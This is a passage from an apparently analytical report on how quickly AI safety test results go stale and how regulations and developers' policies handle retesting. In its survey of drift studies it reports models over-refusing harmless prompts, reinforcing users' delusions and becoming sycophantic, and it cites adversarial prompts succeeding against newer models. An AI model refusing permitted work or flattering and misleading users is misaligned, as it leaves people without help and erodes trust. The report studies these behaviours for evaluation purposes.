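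Consumer chatbots may change more often. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked four chatbots, one of them in two settings, to score the same 55 policies twice a day for 30 days. Most chatbots' scores for past presidents' decisions, on a scale from −5 to +5, differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more after 25 days than after one. But Vasilyev found three sudden changes, with little or no sign of them in the interface. Mistral's answers changed mid-month and stayed changed. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 answered differently and reported a later knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before its successor came out.

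Three changes among four chatbots in a month is a rate of 0.75 per chatbot per month, about ten times the rate for the 189 services. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.15 to 2.2, and two of the three changes were temporary. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, and found a similar mixture of slow drift and sudden jumps. Announced updates explained only some of the jumps.

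A single change to a model can reverse a safety finding. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared two rounds of tests, from August and October 2025, in which a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas talked to a chatbot. In August, the developer version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, under the same model name, it showed about ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. Different teams ran the two rounds, but GPT-4o scored about the same in both, which suggests that the change of team doesn't explain the reversal. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that testing for alignment is "practically for naught" when models can change like this, but GPT-4o's stable scores suggest that this goes too far.

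Changes between named versions are just as irregular. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were statistically indistinguishable, but 4.7 refused 23 more prompts, and its refusal rate on harmless ones rose from 32.9% to 76.6%. On *DelusionEval* (2026), a test of behaviour linked to delusions, the rate of one such behaviour rose from 32% in GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It then fell to 16% in GPT-5.4, whereas extrapolating from the earlier versions would have predicted a further rise.

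Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, ran 726 adversarial prompts on four models and then on their successors. The prompts succeeded more often against the newer GPT and Claude models and less often against the newer Pixtral. The size of the changes is unclear, because the paper reports an overall rise of 8% for GPT, but its separate rates for text and image prompts imply a rise of about 21 percentage points. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) instead found that refusal behaviour was fairly stable within model families. For example, the over-refusal rate rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. A company can't count on that stability, but it knows when it is installing a new version, so unannounced changes are harder to plan for.

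### A formula for fading confidence

In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah express the decay of evidence as a formula. A company starts with some confidence, C₀, that a decision is justified. Without new evidence, its confidence after t months is

C(t) = C₀e^(−λt)

where λ (lambda) is the decay rate. If the company starts at 0.95, needs at least 0.80 to keep relying on the result and has a decay rate of 0.05 a month, the shelf life is

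ln(0.95 / 0.80) / 0.05 = 3.4 months

Under this formula, confidence eventually approaches zero, so a company that waited long enough would be sure that its decision was unjustified. But an old passing result isn't evidence of failure. Srivastava and Sah's own premise is that confidence falls to what it would be with no evidence at all. If F is that floor, the formula should be

C(t) = F + (C₀ − F)e^(−λt)

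With a floor of 0.5 and the same decay rate, the shelf life becomes

ln((0.95 − 0.5) / (0.80 − 0.5)) / 0.05 = 8.1 months

The result now lasts more than twice as long, mainly because the same λ produces a slower decline when there is a floor. In the first month, confidence falls by 0.046 without the floor and by 0.022 with it. If the company chose λ to match an initial fall it had observed, it would need a λ of about 0.106 with the floor, and the shelf life would be only 3.8 months. The company therefore needs to know what its λ measures before using either formula.

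One way to give λ a meaning is to imagine that changes occur suddenly and at random, λ times a month on average, and that after a change the company knows no more than if it had never tested. The chance of no change by time t is e^(−λt), so the company's confidence is

C(t) = e^(−λt)C₀ + (1 − e^(−λt))F

This is the formula with the floor, written differently. A smooth curve can therefore describe a company's uncertainty even if the system changes only in jumps, and the company can estimate λ by counting changes. At the rate of 0.07 a month that Chauvin and colleagues measured, the shelf life in the example would be 5.8 months. That is probably too short for the services they studied, since many of the changes they detected may have been harmless.

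A company should also base the floor on evidence, since it could otherwise lengthen a result's shelf life by choosing an optimistic floor. Raising the floor from 0.5 to 0.7 extends the shelf life from 8.1 months to 18. A sensible starting point is the share of similar products that have met the same limit. If four in five have, the floor is 0.80, which equals the requirement in this example, so the result never expires. But the company could then have released its chatbot without testing it, which suggests that 0.80 is too low a requirement for a product that talks to teenagers about self-harm.

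Srivastava and Sah call their curve illustrative and point out that real decay is often sudden and doesn't always go in one direction. Confidence can also fall below the floor. For example, a company that learns of a new way around its safeguards has more reason to worry than one that has never tested.

### Choosing an interval for sudden changes

When a result fails all at once, the damage depends on how long the failure goes unnoticed. Suppose a test costs c, harmful changes occur λ times a month, and each one does harm worth L a month until a test reveals it. If the company tests every T months, it spends c/T a month on testing. A change is equally likely at any point between two tests, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average and does LT/2 of harm. The total monthly cost is

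c/T + λLT/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−c/T² + λL/2 = 0

T = √(2c / (λL))

For a test that costs $20,000, a rate of 0.1 changes a month and harm of $100,000 a month, this gives

T = √(40,000 / 10,000) = 2 months

The company then spends $10,000 a month on testing and expects another $10,000 a month in undetected harm. The two costs are always equal at the best interval.

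The formula assumes that harmful changes arrive independently at a constant rate, and that a second one is unlikely before the next test. Allowing for a second change makes little difference here, since the exact answer is 2.1 months. The formula also assumes that the test catches every harmful change and that the company fixes the problem immediately.

The weakest assumption is that a test always detects a change. If the chatbot's failure rate rose from 1.25% to 2%, a new sample of 2,000 conversations would show a statistically significant increase only about half the time. With tests T months apart, detecting only half of all changes leaves the average change unnoticed for 1.5T months instead of 0.5T. The best interval shrinks to 1.2 months, and the total cost rises from $20,000 a month to about $35,000. The company might do better to pay for a larger test.

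Steady decay leads to the same formula. If the monthly harm grows by $10,000 with each month since the last test, and each test lets the company undo that growth, then 10,000 replaces λL and the interval is again two months.

With larger harms, the interval soon becomes impractically short. If a harm costs $10 million a month, the company should test every six days. If a harm is irreversible or too grave to price, finding it promptly isn't enough, and the company needs safeguards that don't depend on the next test.

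A cheap, frequent check can shorten the delay without more full tests. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that their hourly check would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for an hourly set of algebra questions. A company could run the full safety test whenever the check raised an alarm. However, only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway return the probabilities the check needs. The check also doesn't detect changes in the users.

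### When the rate is unknown

A rough estimate of λ is often good enough because the formula takes its square root. Suppose the company assumes 0.1 changes a month and tests every two months. If the true rate is 0.4, it should test every month, and testing every two months raises the total cost from $40,000 to $50,000 a month. If the true rate is 0.025, it should test every four months, and testing every two raises the cost from $10,000 to $12,500 a month. Both errors add 25%, but underestimating the rate wastes four times as much money.

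A company that finds several rates plausible should therefore use their average, which reflects the high rates more than a typical value would. If 0.05 and 0.25 seem equally likely, the average is 0.15, and the company should test about every 1.6 months.

A period without harmful changes is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Even if harmful changes occurred at an average rate of 0.25 a month, a product would have a 5% chance of going a whole year without one. A company that wanted to guard against a rate that high would test every 1.3 months, even after a year with no harmful changes.

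### Measuring the rate with a fixed test

To estimate λ, a company can run the same test repeatedly, but first it has to know how much the scores vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares this to checking a laboratory scale, and recommends four steps:

1. Test the same model twice. The difference should be zero, apart from noise.
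2. Change the model by a known amount and see whether the test detects it. Kaplan did this by training models on medical advice, with a varying share of subtly harmful advice.
3. Work out how much of the noise comes from the model and how much from the grader.
4. When a test finds no change, calculate how large a change it could have missed.

The first step has to include every source of ordinary variation. When Vasilyev ran the same prompt twice in one day, the scores for presidential decisions differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points, depending on the chatbot. The difference between consecutive days was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger, probably because Vasilyev listed the decisions in a new order each day. A company that used only same-day runs to measure ordinary variation might have mistaken this increase for drift.

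A company that expects gradual decay can fit a straight line to its results. Suppose it grades 2,000 conversations a month for a year, starting from a failure rate of 1.25%. Each result has a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, so the standard error of the monthly trend is

0.25 / √143 = 0.02 points

where 143 is the sum of the squared distances of the 12 months from their midpoint. If the measured rise is 0.06 points a month, the failure rate should reach the 2% limit after 12.5 months. But the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10 points. The chatbot may have crossed the limit months ago, or it may have another two years. After only three monthly tests, the uncertainty would be about 0.35 points a month in either direction, which is too large to be of any use.

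If the company expects sudden changes, it should count them instead. It can also monitor sudden and slow changes at the same time. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring framework for search and recommendation systems, runs every four hours and compares each result with the average of the past seven days to catch sudden changes. It also compares the seven-day average with a 30-day average to catch slow ones. The first check triggers a warning at a drop of 1.5 points and the second at 1.0. The lower threshold makes sense because averages are less noisy than single runs. MOSS also raises an alarm if scores suddenly improve by two points, because a data fault is more likely than a real improvement.

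Even a careful test can miss drift. When one of Kaplan's models reasoned before answering, its answers hardly changed until 90% of its medical training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. In an earlier trial, Kaplan found that two of seven kinds of behaviour shifted clearly while the overall score across all seven stayed the same. A company that tracks one overall score in one setting may therefore underestimate λ.

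The settings also have to stay the same between runs. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two questions about veterinary dilemmas between two rounds of testing. But the refusals also depended on the model's reasoning setting. In one setting it refused none of 480 attempts, and in two others at least 471. Anyone who switched settings between rounds could have mistaken that difference for a change over time.

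A fixed test can't detect changes in the users or the rules, so the company has to estimate those rates separately. It can estimate the first from recent conversations and the second from how often past rule revisions have invalidated its results. If system updates, user changes and rule changes are independent, their rates add. Suppose harmful changes occur 0.07 times a month because of silent system updates, 0.02 times because of users and 0.01 times because of new rules, for a total of 0.1, the rate in the earlier example. If the company then switches to a dated model version that does stay fixed, the rate falls to 0.03, and the best interval rises from two months to 3.7.

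### How laboratories time their recalibrations

Laboratories have the same problem with scales and thermometers, and many use an instrument's past checks to decide when to check it next. A technician might recalibrate a new scale after a year, then wait longer the next time if it was still accurate enough, or less time if it wasn't. The technician records the reading before adjusting the scale, because afterwards nobody can tell how far it had drifted. Likewise, a chatbot company should save its test result before it fixes the failures.

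A laboratory with many similar instruments can pool their records. Suppose 90 of 100 thermometers are still accurate enough after 12 months. If they fail at a constant rate, that rate is

λ = −ln(0.90) / 12 = 0.0088 a month

If the laboratory wants 95% of them to be accurate enough when they come in for recalibration, the interval should be

−ln(0.95) / 0.0088 = 5.8 months

A company with 40 chatbot deployments could do the same. If 34 are still within its limit after three months, λ is 0.054 a month. To keep 90% within the limit until the next test, the company would need to test every 1.9 months. With only 40 deployments, the right interval could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 4.3 months.

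Pooling works less well for chatbots than for thermometers, which mostly drift separately. If all 40 deployments use the same model, one update can push them all over the limit on the same day, and the company has then observed one event rather than 40. The company also builds up records more slowly than a laboratory does. A laboratory may keep a thermometer for decades, but a company may replace its model after a few months, before it has learned how often results for that model go wrong.

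## What existing rules say about testing again

Few AI companies have the long records that laboratories use to time their recalibrations, but examiners, regulators and developers still have to decide when an old result is no longer valid. Some rules give a result a fixed expiry date, some let it stand until a particular event, such as a product redesign, and others require someone to keep monitoring the system in use. Many rules combine these approaches.

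### Expiry dates

Scores on TOEFL and IELTS, two widely used English tests, last two years because people's English can change even when the test stays the same. An applicant who scores well and then spends a year working in another language may lose some fluency before a course begins, and the university has no way of knowing. GRE scores last five years. The longer limit makes sense if reasoning skills fade more slowly than a foreign language, although test providers also earn more when scores expire sooner.

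A fixed expiry date can be badly wrong for an individual. Somebody who took IELTS three years ago and has worked in London since has probably improved, but their score has expired anyway. The organizations behind IELTS therefore advise universities to accept an older score if the applicant can show they have kept up their English. COTAN makes a similar exception for old norms that new data support.

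The European Union's AI Act limits how long certificates for some "high-risk" AI systems stay valid. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, listed in Annex I, and sensitive uses such as hiring, listed in Annex III. Some need a certificate from an outside assessor, called a notified body. According to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*, a certificate can last up to five years for an Annex I system and four for an Annex III system, and the assessor can renew it for further periods of the same length after a re-assessment. The assessor can also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate early if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider doesn't correct the problem, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 44*.

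The four-year limit affects only some Annex III systems. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it noted that only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, currently involve notified bodies. A company that sells hiring software assesses its own product, so it has no certificate to expire. The invented company's general-purpose chatbot would probably not count as high-risk.

Four years is also a long time for an AI system. At the invented rate of 0.1 harmful changes a month, a company should expect 4.8 of them before a four-year certificate runs out, and the chance of having none is

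e^(−0.1 × 48) = 0.8%

A certificate with two years left is therefore weak evidence that the system still behaves as it did when the assessor examined it. The Act relies on other rules to catch changes before the certificate expires.

The best argument for a fixed retesting date is that it works even if nobody notices a change. A company can't avoid the test by claiming its product hasn't changed, and the test may reveal a change the company didn't know about, such as an unannounced update by its model provider. But one date can't suit every product, and a fixed date can encourage people to trust a result until then, even if they already have reason to doubt it.

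### Changes that call for a new study

American regulators set no fixed dates for validating hiring methods again in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which they adopted in 1978. The Guidelines mainly cover methods with an "adverse impact", meaning methods that select people of one race, sex or ethnic group at a substantially lower rate than others. An employer that wants to keep using such a method generally needs evidence that it is valid for the job.

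Under Section 5K, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), an employer that has shown a test is valid needs no further studies until the existing one is due for review. There are "no absolutes" in deciding when a study is outdated. The employer should consider all the circumstances, including how it validated the test and whether the labour market or the job has changed.

Both of those changes have close equivalents in AI. A change in the labour market can change who applies for a job, much as a chatbot becoming popular with teenagers changes who talks to it. A change in the job can change what counts as good performance, as can a change in the behavioural standard or in what users need. Dahlke and colleagues later found that changing demands were a bigger problem for predictions than old scores, which supports including the job in Section 5K.

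The Guidelines set no age limit for a validity study, but they do suggest a limit on how far ahead an employer may look. An employer may assess applicants for a junior job on how they would do in a senior one if most of those who stay will probably be promoted within a reasonable period, which "will seldom be more than 5 years". The employer may not do this if there is reason to doubt that the senior job will still require similar skills by then.

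The Guidelines also let an employer with incomplete evidence keep using a test during a new study, provided it already has substantial evidence of validity and the study is designed to supply the rest within a reasonable time. If the study doesn't show that the test is valid, the employer can't use this provision to defend its interim use of the test. An AI company would face a similar choice if it learned that its safety result had lapsed, since a new test takes time and the product is already on sale. Under a similar rule, the company could keep selling the product during the new test, but it couldn't use the rule as a defence if the test didn't support the earlier result.

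A new use can require more evidence even if no time has passed. The Guidelines warn that evidence that supports using a test as a pass-or-fail screen may not support using it to rank applicants by score. Similarly, a safety test that shows a chatbot is under a 2% limit may be too imprecise to show that it is safer than a rival.

The AERA standards leave it to a test's publisher to judge when to produce new norms and when to revise the test. A publisher doesn't have to revise or withdraw a useful test just because it is old. But the publisher is responsible for monitoring new research, changes in the subject the test covers and changes in how people should use the test, and for revising or withdrawing it if these make its scores misleading.

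Rules like these direct effort to where something has changed and avoid needless studies of a stable test for a stable job. Their weakness is that they rely on someone to notice the change and decide that it matters, usually the employer or publisher, who would have to pay for the new study. An employer can also conclude in good faith that a job hasn't changed, only for a judge to disagree years later.

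### The Guidelines' uncertain future

In February 2026, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces American employment discrimination law, asked the Justice Department whether the law's "disparate impact" provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. Under these provisions, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group, even without intending to discriminate. On 9 June, the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) replied that the EEOC's interpretations, including the Uniform Guidelines, "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

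The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirements that hiring methods be related to the job, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the work. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the Guidelines. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review.

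A proposal doesn't repeal anything, however. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says the Justice Department's opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact. On 24 June, 15 days after the opinion, federal officials extended the approval for record-keeping under the Guidelines until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

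This dispute is about discrimination law, not about when a validity study becomes outdated. If the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, employers will lose one legal reason to keep their studies current, but jobs and labour markets will still change. Section 5K could disappear without anyone having argued that it was wrong, which shows that a duty to retest can be fragile if it depends on a more controversial one.

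### When is a change big enough?

In addition to certificates, the AI Act requires providers to reassess a high-risk system, or have it reassessed, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The July amendment did not change this rule.

As an exception, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and documented them in the original assessment. Oxford AIGI similarly suggests fixing in advance how far a learning system may move from its tested state. This approach works only as well as the provider can predict the effects of the learning.

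A significant design change also brings older high-risk systems under the Act's main requirements. The European Union has postponed these requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without additional certification until the design changes significantly.

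The law firm Cobalt objects that the regulation doesn't clarify which changes are big enough to have this effect. The original Act's preamble gives some help by treating a significant change here as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but that definition still leaves difficult cases. For example, a company's hiring software might run on another firm's language model. When that firm releases a new version, the company switches to it by changing one line in a settings file. This hardly looks like a new design, but the software may now rank applicants quite differently.

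This grace period can also discourage improvements. Suppose two companies make similar hiring software, and one sells its first copy in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. The second company must meet the new requirements immediately, while the first can keep selling its unchanged product without meeting them. If the first company then discovers a flaw that only a redesign can fix, it might leave the flaw in place, because the redesign would bring the product under all the requirements at once.

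The grace period has the reasonable purpose of sparing companies from recertifying products that were lawful when they went on sale. But it means a change in the standard doesn't by itself require a new assessment. The Union's ban on nudification apps is stricter because it also covers products already on the market.

### Watching the system in use

Monitoring is the AI Act's third method. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime to check that it still complies. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a common template for monitoring plans. The July amendment removed that power, and the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply. The European Union says this lets providers adapt monitoring to their own organizations.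 The change may also make providers' results harder to compare.

Monitoring has its strongest advocates among people who want outside auditors to examine AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks", because companies adjust their models and software and users change their behaviour. They would match the method to the speed of the change:

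- Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as a company's safety culture, in depth at regular intervals.
- A major event, such as a new release or a serious incident, would lead to a separate review.
- Automated checks would run continuously on whatever changes fastest, such as a model's responses through its developer interface.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The chatbot company could, for example, treat its 1.25% failure rate as valid only while teenagers account for less than 20% of sensitive conversations. A program that tracked the teenage share could then withdraw the result without waiting for a manager to acknowledge that the product had changed. Choosing the assumptions would still require judgement, and nobody had measured the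 teenage failure rate precisely enough to be sure that 20% was the right limit.

Monitoring can reveal a change in users that a company would never report as a change to its product. But frequent checks can also raise many false alarms. Suppose the company grades 200 conversations a day and raises an alarm whenever more than 2% fail, which means five or more failures. If the true failure rate stays at 1.25%, the company will see an average of 2.5 failures a day, but chance alone will produce at least five on about 11% of days. That is about 39 false alarms a year for a product that hasn't changed, and staff may soon stop investigating them.

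Adding up a week's results solves most of this problem. With 1,400 conversations, the alarm sounds at 29 failures, a number an unchanged product would reach about once in three years. If the true failure rate rose to 3%, the first full week of results would trigger the alarm about 98% of the time. The drawback is a delay of several days.

Testing more often doesn't reveal problems that the tests don't measure. OpenAI would not have learned that GPT-4o had become sycophantic in April 2025 by running its release tests more often, because none of them measured sycophancy. When a company monitors its own systems, outsiders also have to trust its reports. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much access auditors have and how little they must take on trust. They consider the top two not yet feasible, and only the highest could rule out serious deception by the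 company.

### Developers' own intervals

Leading AI developers have also written rules for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares 12 companies' published policies on severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. As of December 2025, nine of the policies addressed when or how often to evaluate models; the exceptions were those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. All 12 covered how the company would update the policy itself.

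All nine policies address repeat testing, but they don't necessarily set a demanding schedule. Two of the nine companies, Magic and Naver, did not also commit to drawing out a model's full abilities when they test it. Without that effort, even frequent tests may underestimate a model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all started with numerical intervals based on "effective compute". This is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods that achieve more with the same hardware. They have since changed these intervals:

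| Company | First policy | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | 2024: after a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of improvements made after training |
| OpenAI | 2023: whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | 2025: for new frontier models, and for major changes in how it deploys a model; no fixed multiple |
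| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim to test after every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: regular tests; no fixed multiple or number of months |

How long such an interval lasts depends on how quickly a company scales up. Suppose its effective compute grows tenfold a year. The time it takes to grow by a factor of k is

12 × log₁₀(k) months

This gives 3.6 months for a doubling, 7.2 months for a fourfold increase and 9.3 months for a sixfold one. In this example, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's three-month limits would have run out long before their compute limits. But a single large training run can pass several of these multiples in a few weeks and reach the compute limit first, so it makes sense to have both kinds of limit.

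Anthropic said it had doubled its three-month interval to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Testing more often does leave testers less time to find out what a model can do. OpenAI explained in 2025 that its models were improving more often without major training runs, and that it was building more automated tests to keep up. This is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, because a model can gain new abilities through better tools or further training that uses relatively little computing power. It is a less convincing reason to have no numerical limit. OpenAI could have kept the old limit as a backstop, which would have made it easier for outsiders to tell whether the company was late.

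Anthropic changed its approach again in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy introduced the Risk Reports that METR has been reviewing and scheduled them three to six months apart, making fixed intervals prominent again. A report on that schedule can cover all of a company's models together, including those it uses only internally, but it will often be out of date about the newest model. As METR's October review showed, a successor can appear before outsiders have finished assessing the old report.

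Naver's policy commits it to testing every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. The schedule limits how long a slow change can go unnoticed, and the sixfold threshold prompts an earlier test after a sudden jump. But it isn't clear what a sixfold increase would mean on a test where the previous model already scored 50%.

### How firm are these promises?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

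Risk treatment, the part of the rating that includes continuous monitoring, had a median score of 21%. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. A company with a vague policy might still test its models every week, but nobody outside could hold it to that.

Two of the problems that Stelling and colleagues found are directly relevant to how long a result stays valid. First, many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. If a policy calls for a new test "as appropriate", only the company decides when to test again. Second, some companies weakened their commitments when they revised their policies, without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues note that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation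 from a weakened commitment. Anthropic did give a reason for moving to six months, which outsiders can evaluate.

They also found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, so what looks like a safety limit depends partly on how risky other companies' models are. If all the companies' models become more dangerous together, each company can truthfully report that its own model adds little to the risk from the others.

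Some policies avoid this by fixing the comparison in time. METR quotes OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk, which concerns how much a model helps novices compared with the "baseline of tools available in 2021". Google DeepMind's threshold uses a baseline without generative AI. Better AI search tools can't make either threshold easier to satisfy, unlike in the invented example of the dangerous laboratory task. But testers need a control group that uses only old tools, which becomes harder to recruit and less realistic each year.

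### What lawmakers have added

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of these promises legally binding. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The passage METR quotes requires them to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

The law doesn't specify how often a company must test a model. It requires the company to review its framework every year and to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose.

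A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Letting companies set their own testing schedules means each can choose one that suits its models, and the state doesn't have to guess the right interval. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company can be fined for missing a three-month deadline it set itself, but probably not if it committed only to testing "regularly".

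Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. For each such model, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The report must state the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

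The signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the explanation has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include:

- the model's abilities or behavioural tendencies have changed, for instance through further training or new tools
- people are using the model differently, or companies have built it into different products
- a serious incident or near miss has occurred
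- new developments have undermined the validity of the old tests outside the conditions in which they were run, or testing methods have greatly improved.

If the company is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The Code also requires signatories to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include cases where the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will be out within a month.

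Another provision, quoted by METR, requires companies to define measurable levels for each serious risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. A model that has passed the highest level can keep improving without triggering another warning, so the company has to add a higher one.

Of the existing rules, the Code is closest to the AERA standards on validity, because under the Code a result can expire when its use changes or when the test turns out to be poor evidence. Its main weakness is that the company usually decides whether it has "reasonable grounds" for an update. The six-month rule limits how long a company can put off that decision, but it doesn't apply if the model hasn't changed.

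### Changes that the rules overlook

Most of these AI rules are better at catching changes in a model than changes in its users or in the standard of good behaviour:

| Rule or proposal | Does a change in the model count? | Does a change in users or uses count? | Does a change in standards count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: substantial modification | Yes | Only a new intended purpose | No |
| AI Act: monitoring | Yes | If it affects measured performance | Only if the legal requirements change |
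| Developers' compute intervals | Yes | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Not specifically | Through the yearly review of the framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Better test methods count; changed opinions aren't mentioned |
| Brundage and colleagues | Yes | Yes | If the audit lists the standard as an assumption |

Suppose each of these rules had applied to the chatbot company when teenagers rose from 5% to 30% of its sensitive conversations. A compute interval wouldn't have required a new test, because nobody had trained a new model. The rule on substantial modifications wouldn't have required one either, because the chatbot's purpose was still general conversation. Monitoring could have revealed the rise in failures. The Code's rule on changed use might also have applied, if the company had considered the shift to be material.

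The company's new rules on self-harm would be even easier to miss, because they changed what counted as a failure without changing the model, the users or the law. Only a rule that tied the result to a dated standard would have required regrading. The Uniform Guidelines were written for clerks and factory workers, but they would have handled both cases better than most of the AI rules because they take into account who is applying and what the job requires.

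Some of this neglect is reasonable. Developers' policies and California's law are mainly about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Whether a model can do that depends mostly on the model and its safeguards, and one malicious user in a hundred million may be enough to cause the harm. An increase in the share of teenage users from 5% to 30% hardly changes that risk. But the overall rate of everyday harms depends on who is asking and about what, so a company that copied the frontier developers' schedules to monitor those harms would be tracking the wrong changes.

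## Principles for setting and ending a shelf life

The evidence on human tests, medical predictions and AI systems suggests six principles that would cover changes in users and standards as well as changes in the model:

1. Attach the expiry to a claim, not to a test.
2. Record the system, the users, the standard and the date behind the claim.
3. Name in advance the changes that would end its validity.
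4. Combine these triggers with a maximum age.
5. Choose a remedy that fits what has changed.
6. Treat an expired result as unknown, not as failed.

These are proposals. Several have precedents, but nobody has yet shown that companies make better decisions by following them.

### Earlier proposals

Gekker and colleagues (2025) list "expected shelf life" among six things to settle when designing a set of safety tests. They advise designers to estimate how long the set will stay relevant, and to plan its upkeep or set a deadline for finishing it, because AI models quickly outgrow benchmarks. That is a sensible priority for tests of dangerous abilities, but results can expire in other ways too. The paper also doesn't explain how to make the estimate.

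*Evaluation Cards* includes a reporting checklist for evaluators to document how they plan to update or retire an evaluation, how they will decide whether it is still valid for new models, what will trigger a re-evaluation, and who maintains it. The suggested triggers are shifts in performance, saturation, leaked questions and changes to the model or system. They don't include changes in users or in the behavioural standard.

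Evaluators rarely publish this kind of information. The online tool that accompanies the checklist covers 635 benchmarks and has a field for whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, out of use or superseded, but nobody had filled it in for any of them. The field is new and voluntary, so the blanks don't prove that evaluators have no plans. But the literature behind the checklist has a similar gap, since only 39 of its 730 recommendations (5%) concern monitoring after release.

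Aviation has a stricter tradition. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use to certify aircraft software. A tool keeps its approval if nothing has changed. If the tool changes, the applicant must work out which parts of the approval to renew. If only its surroundings change, the approval lapses unless the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent.

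Zietsman wants the documents that govern AI systems, such as system prompts, to state which events end their validity, how long they last if no such event occurs, and who must start the review. According to Zietsman, no current AI governance instrument does this. The European Union's Code of Practice comes close for safety reports, with its list of conditions and six-month rule. The same three elements would suit test results well, though Zietsman isn't writing about them.

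### The argument for an expiry date

The case for putting a date on a result has five premises:

1. A company that relies on a result assumes that some claim is true now, not just that it was true on the day of the test.
2. The claim depends on the system, the users, the standard, the test and sometimes a comparison group, all of which can change.
3. Some changes would make the claim false or leave it without support, and the company won't notice all of them.
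4. The chance of an unnoticed change therefore grows with time, until it is more than the decision can tolerate.
5. People tend to keep relying on old results unless something obliges them to check.

When a company starts relying on an evaluation result, it should set a date after which it will stop relying on that result unless it runs a new check.

The first premise limits the conclusion to claims about the present, because observations tied to a specific date don't expire. Researchers have detected unannounced model changes, which are good evidence for the third premise.

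The fourth depends on how often harmful changes happen and how much risk the company accepts. At the invented rate of 0.1 a month, the chance of at least one within six months is
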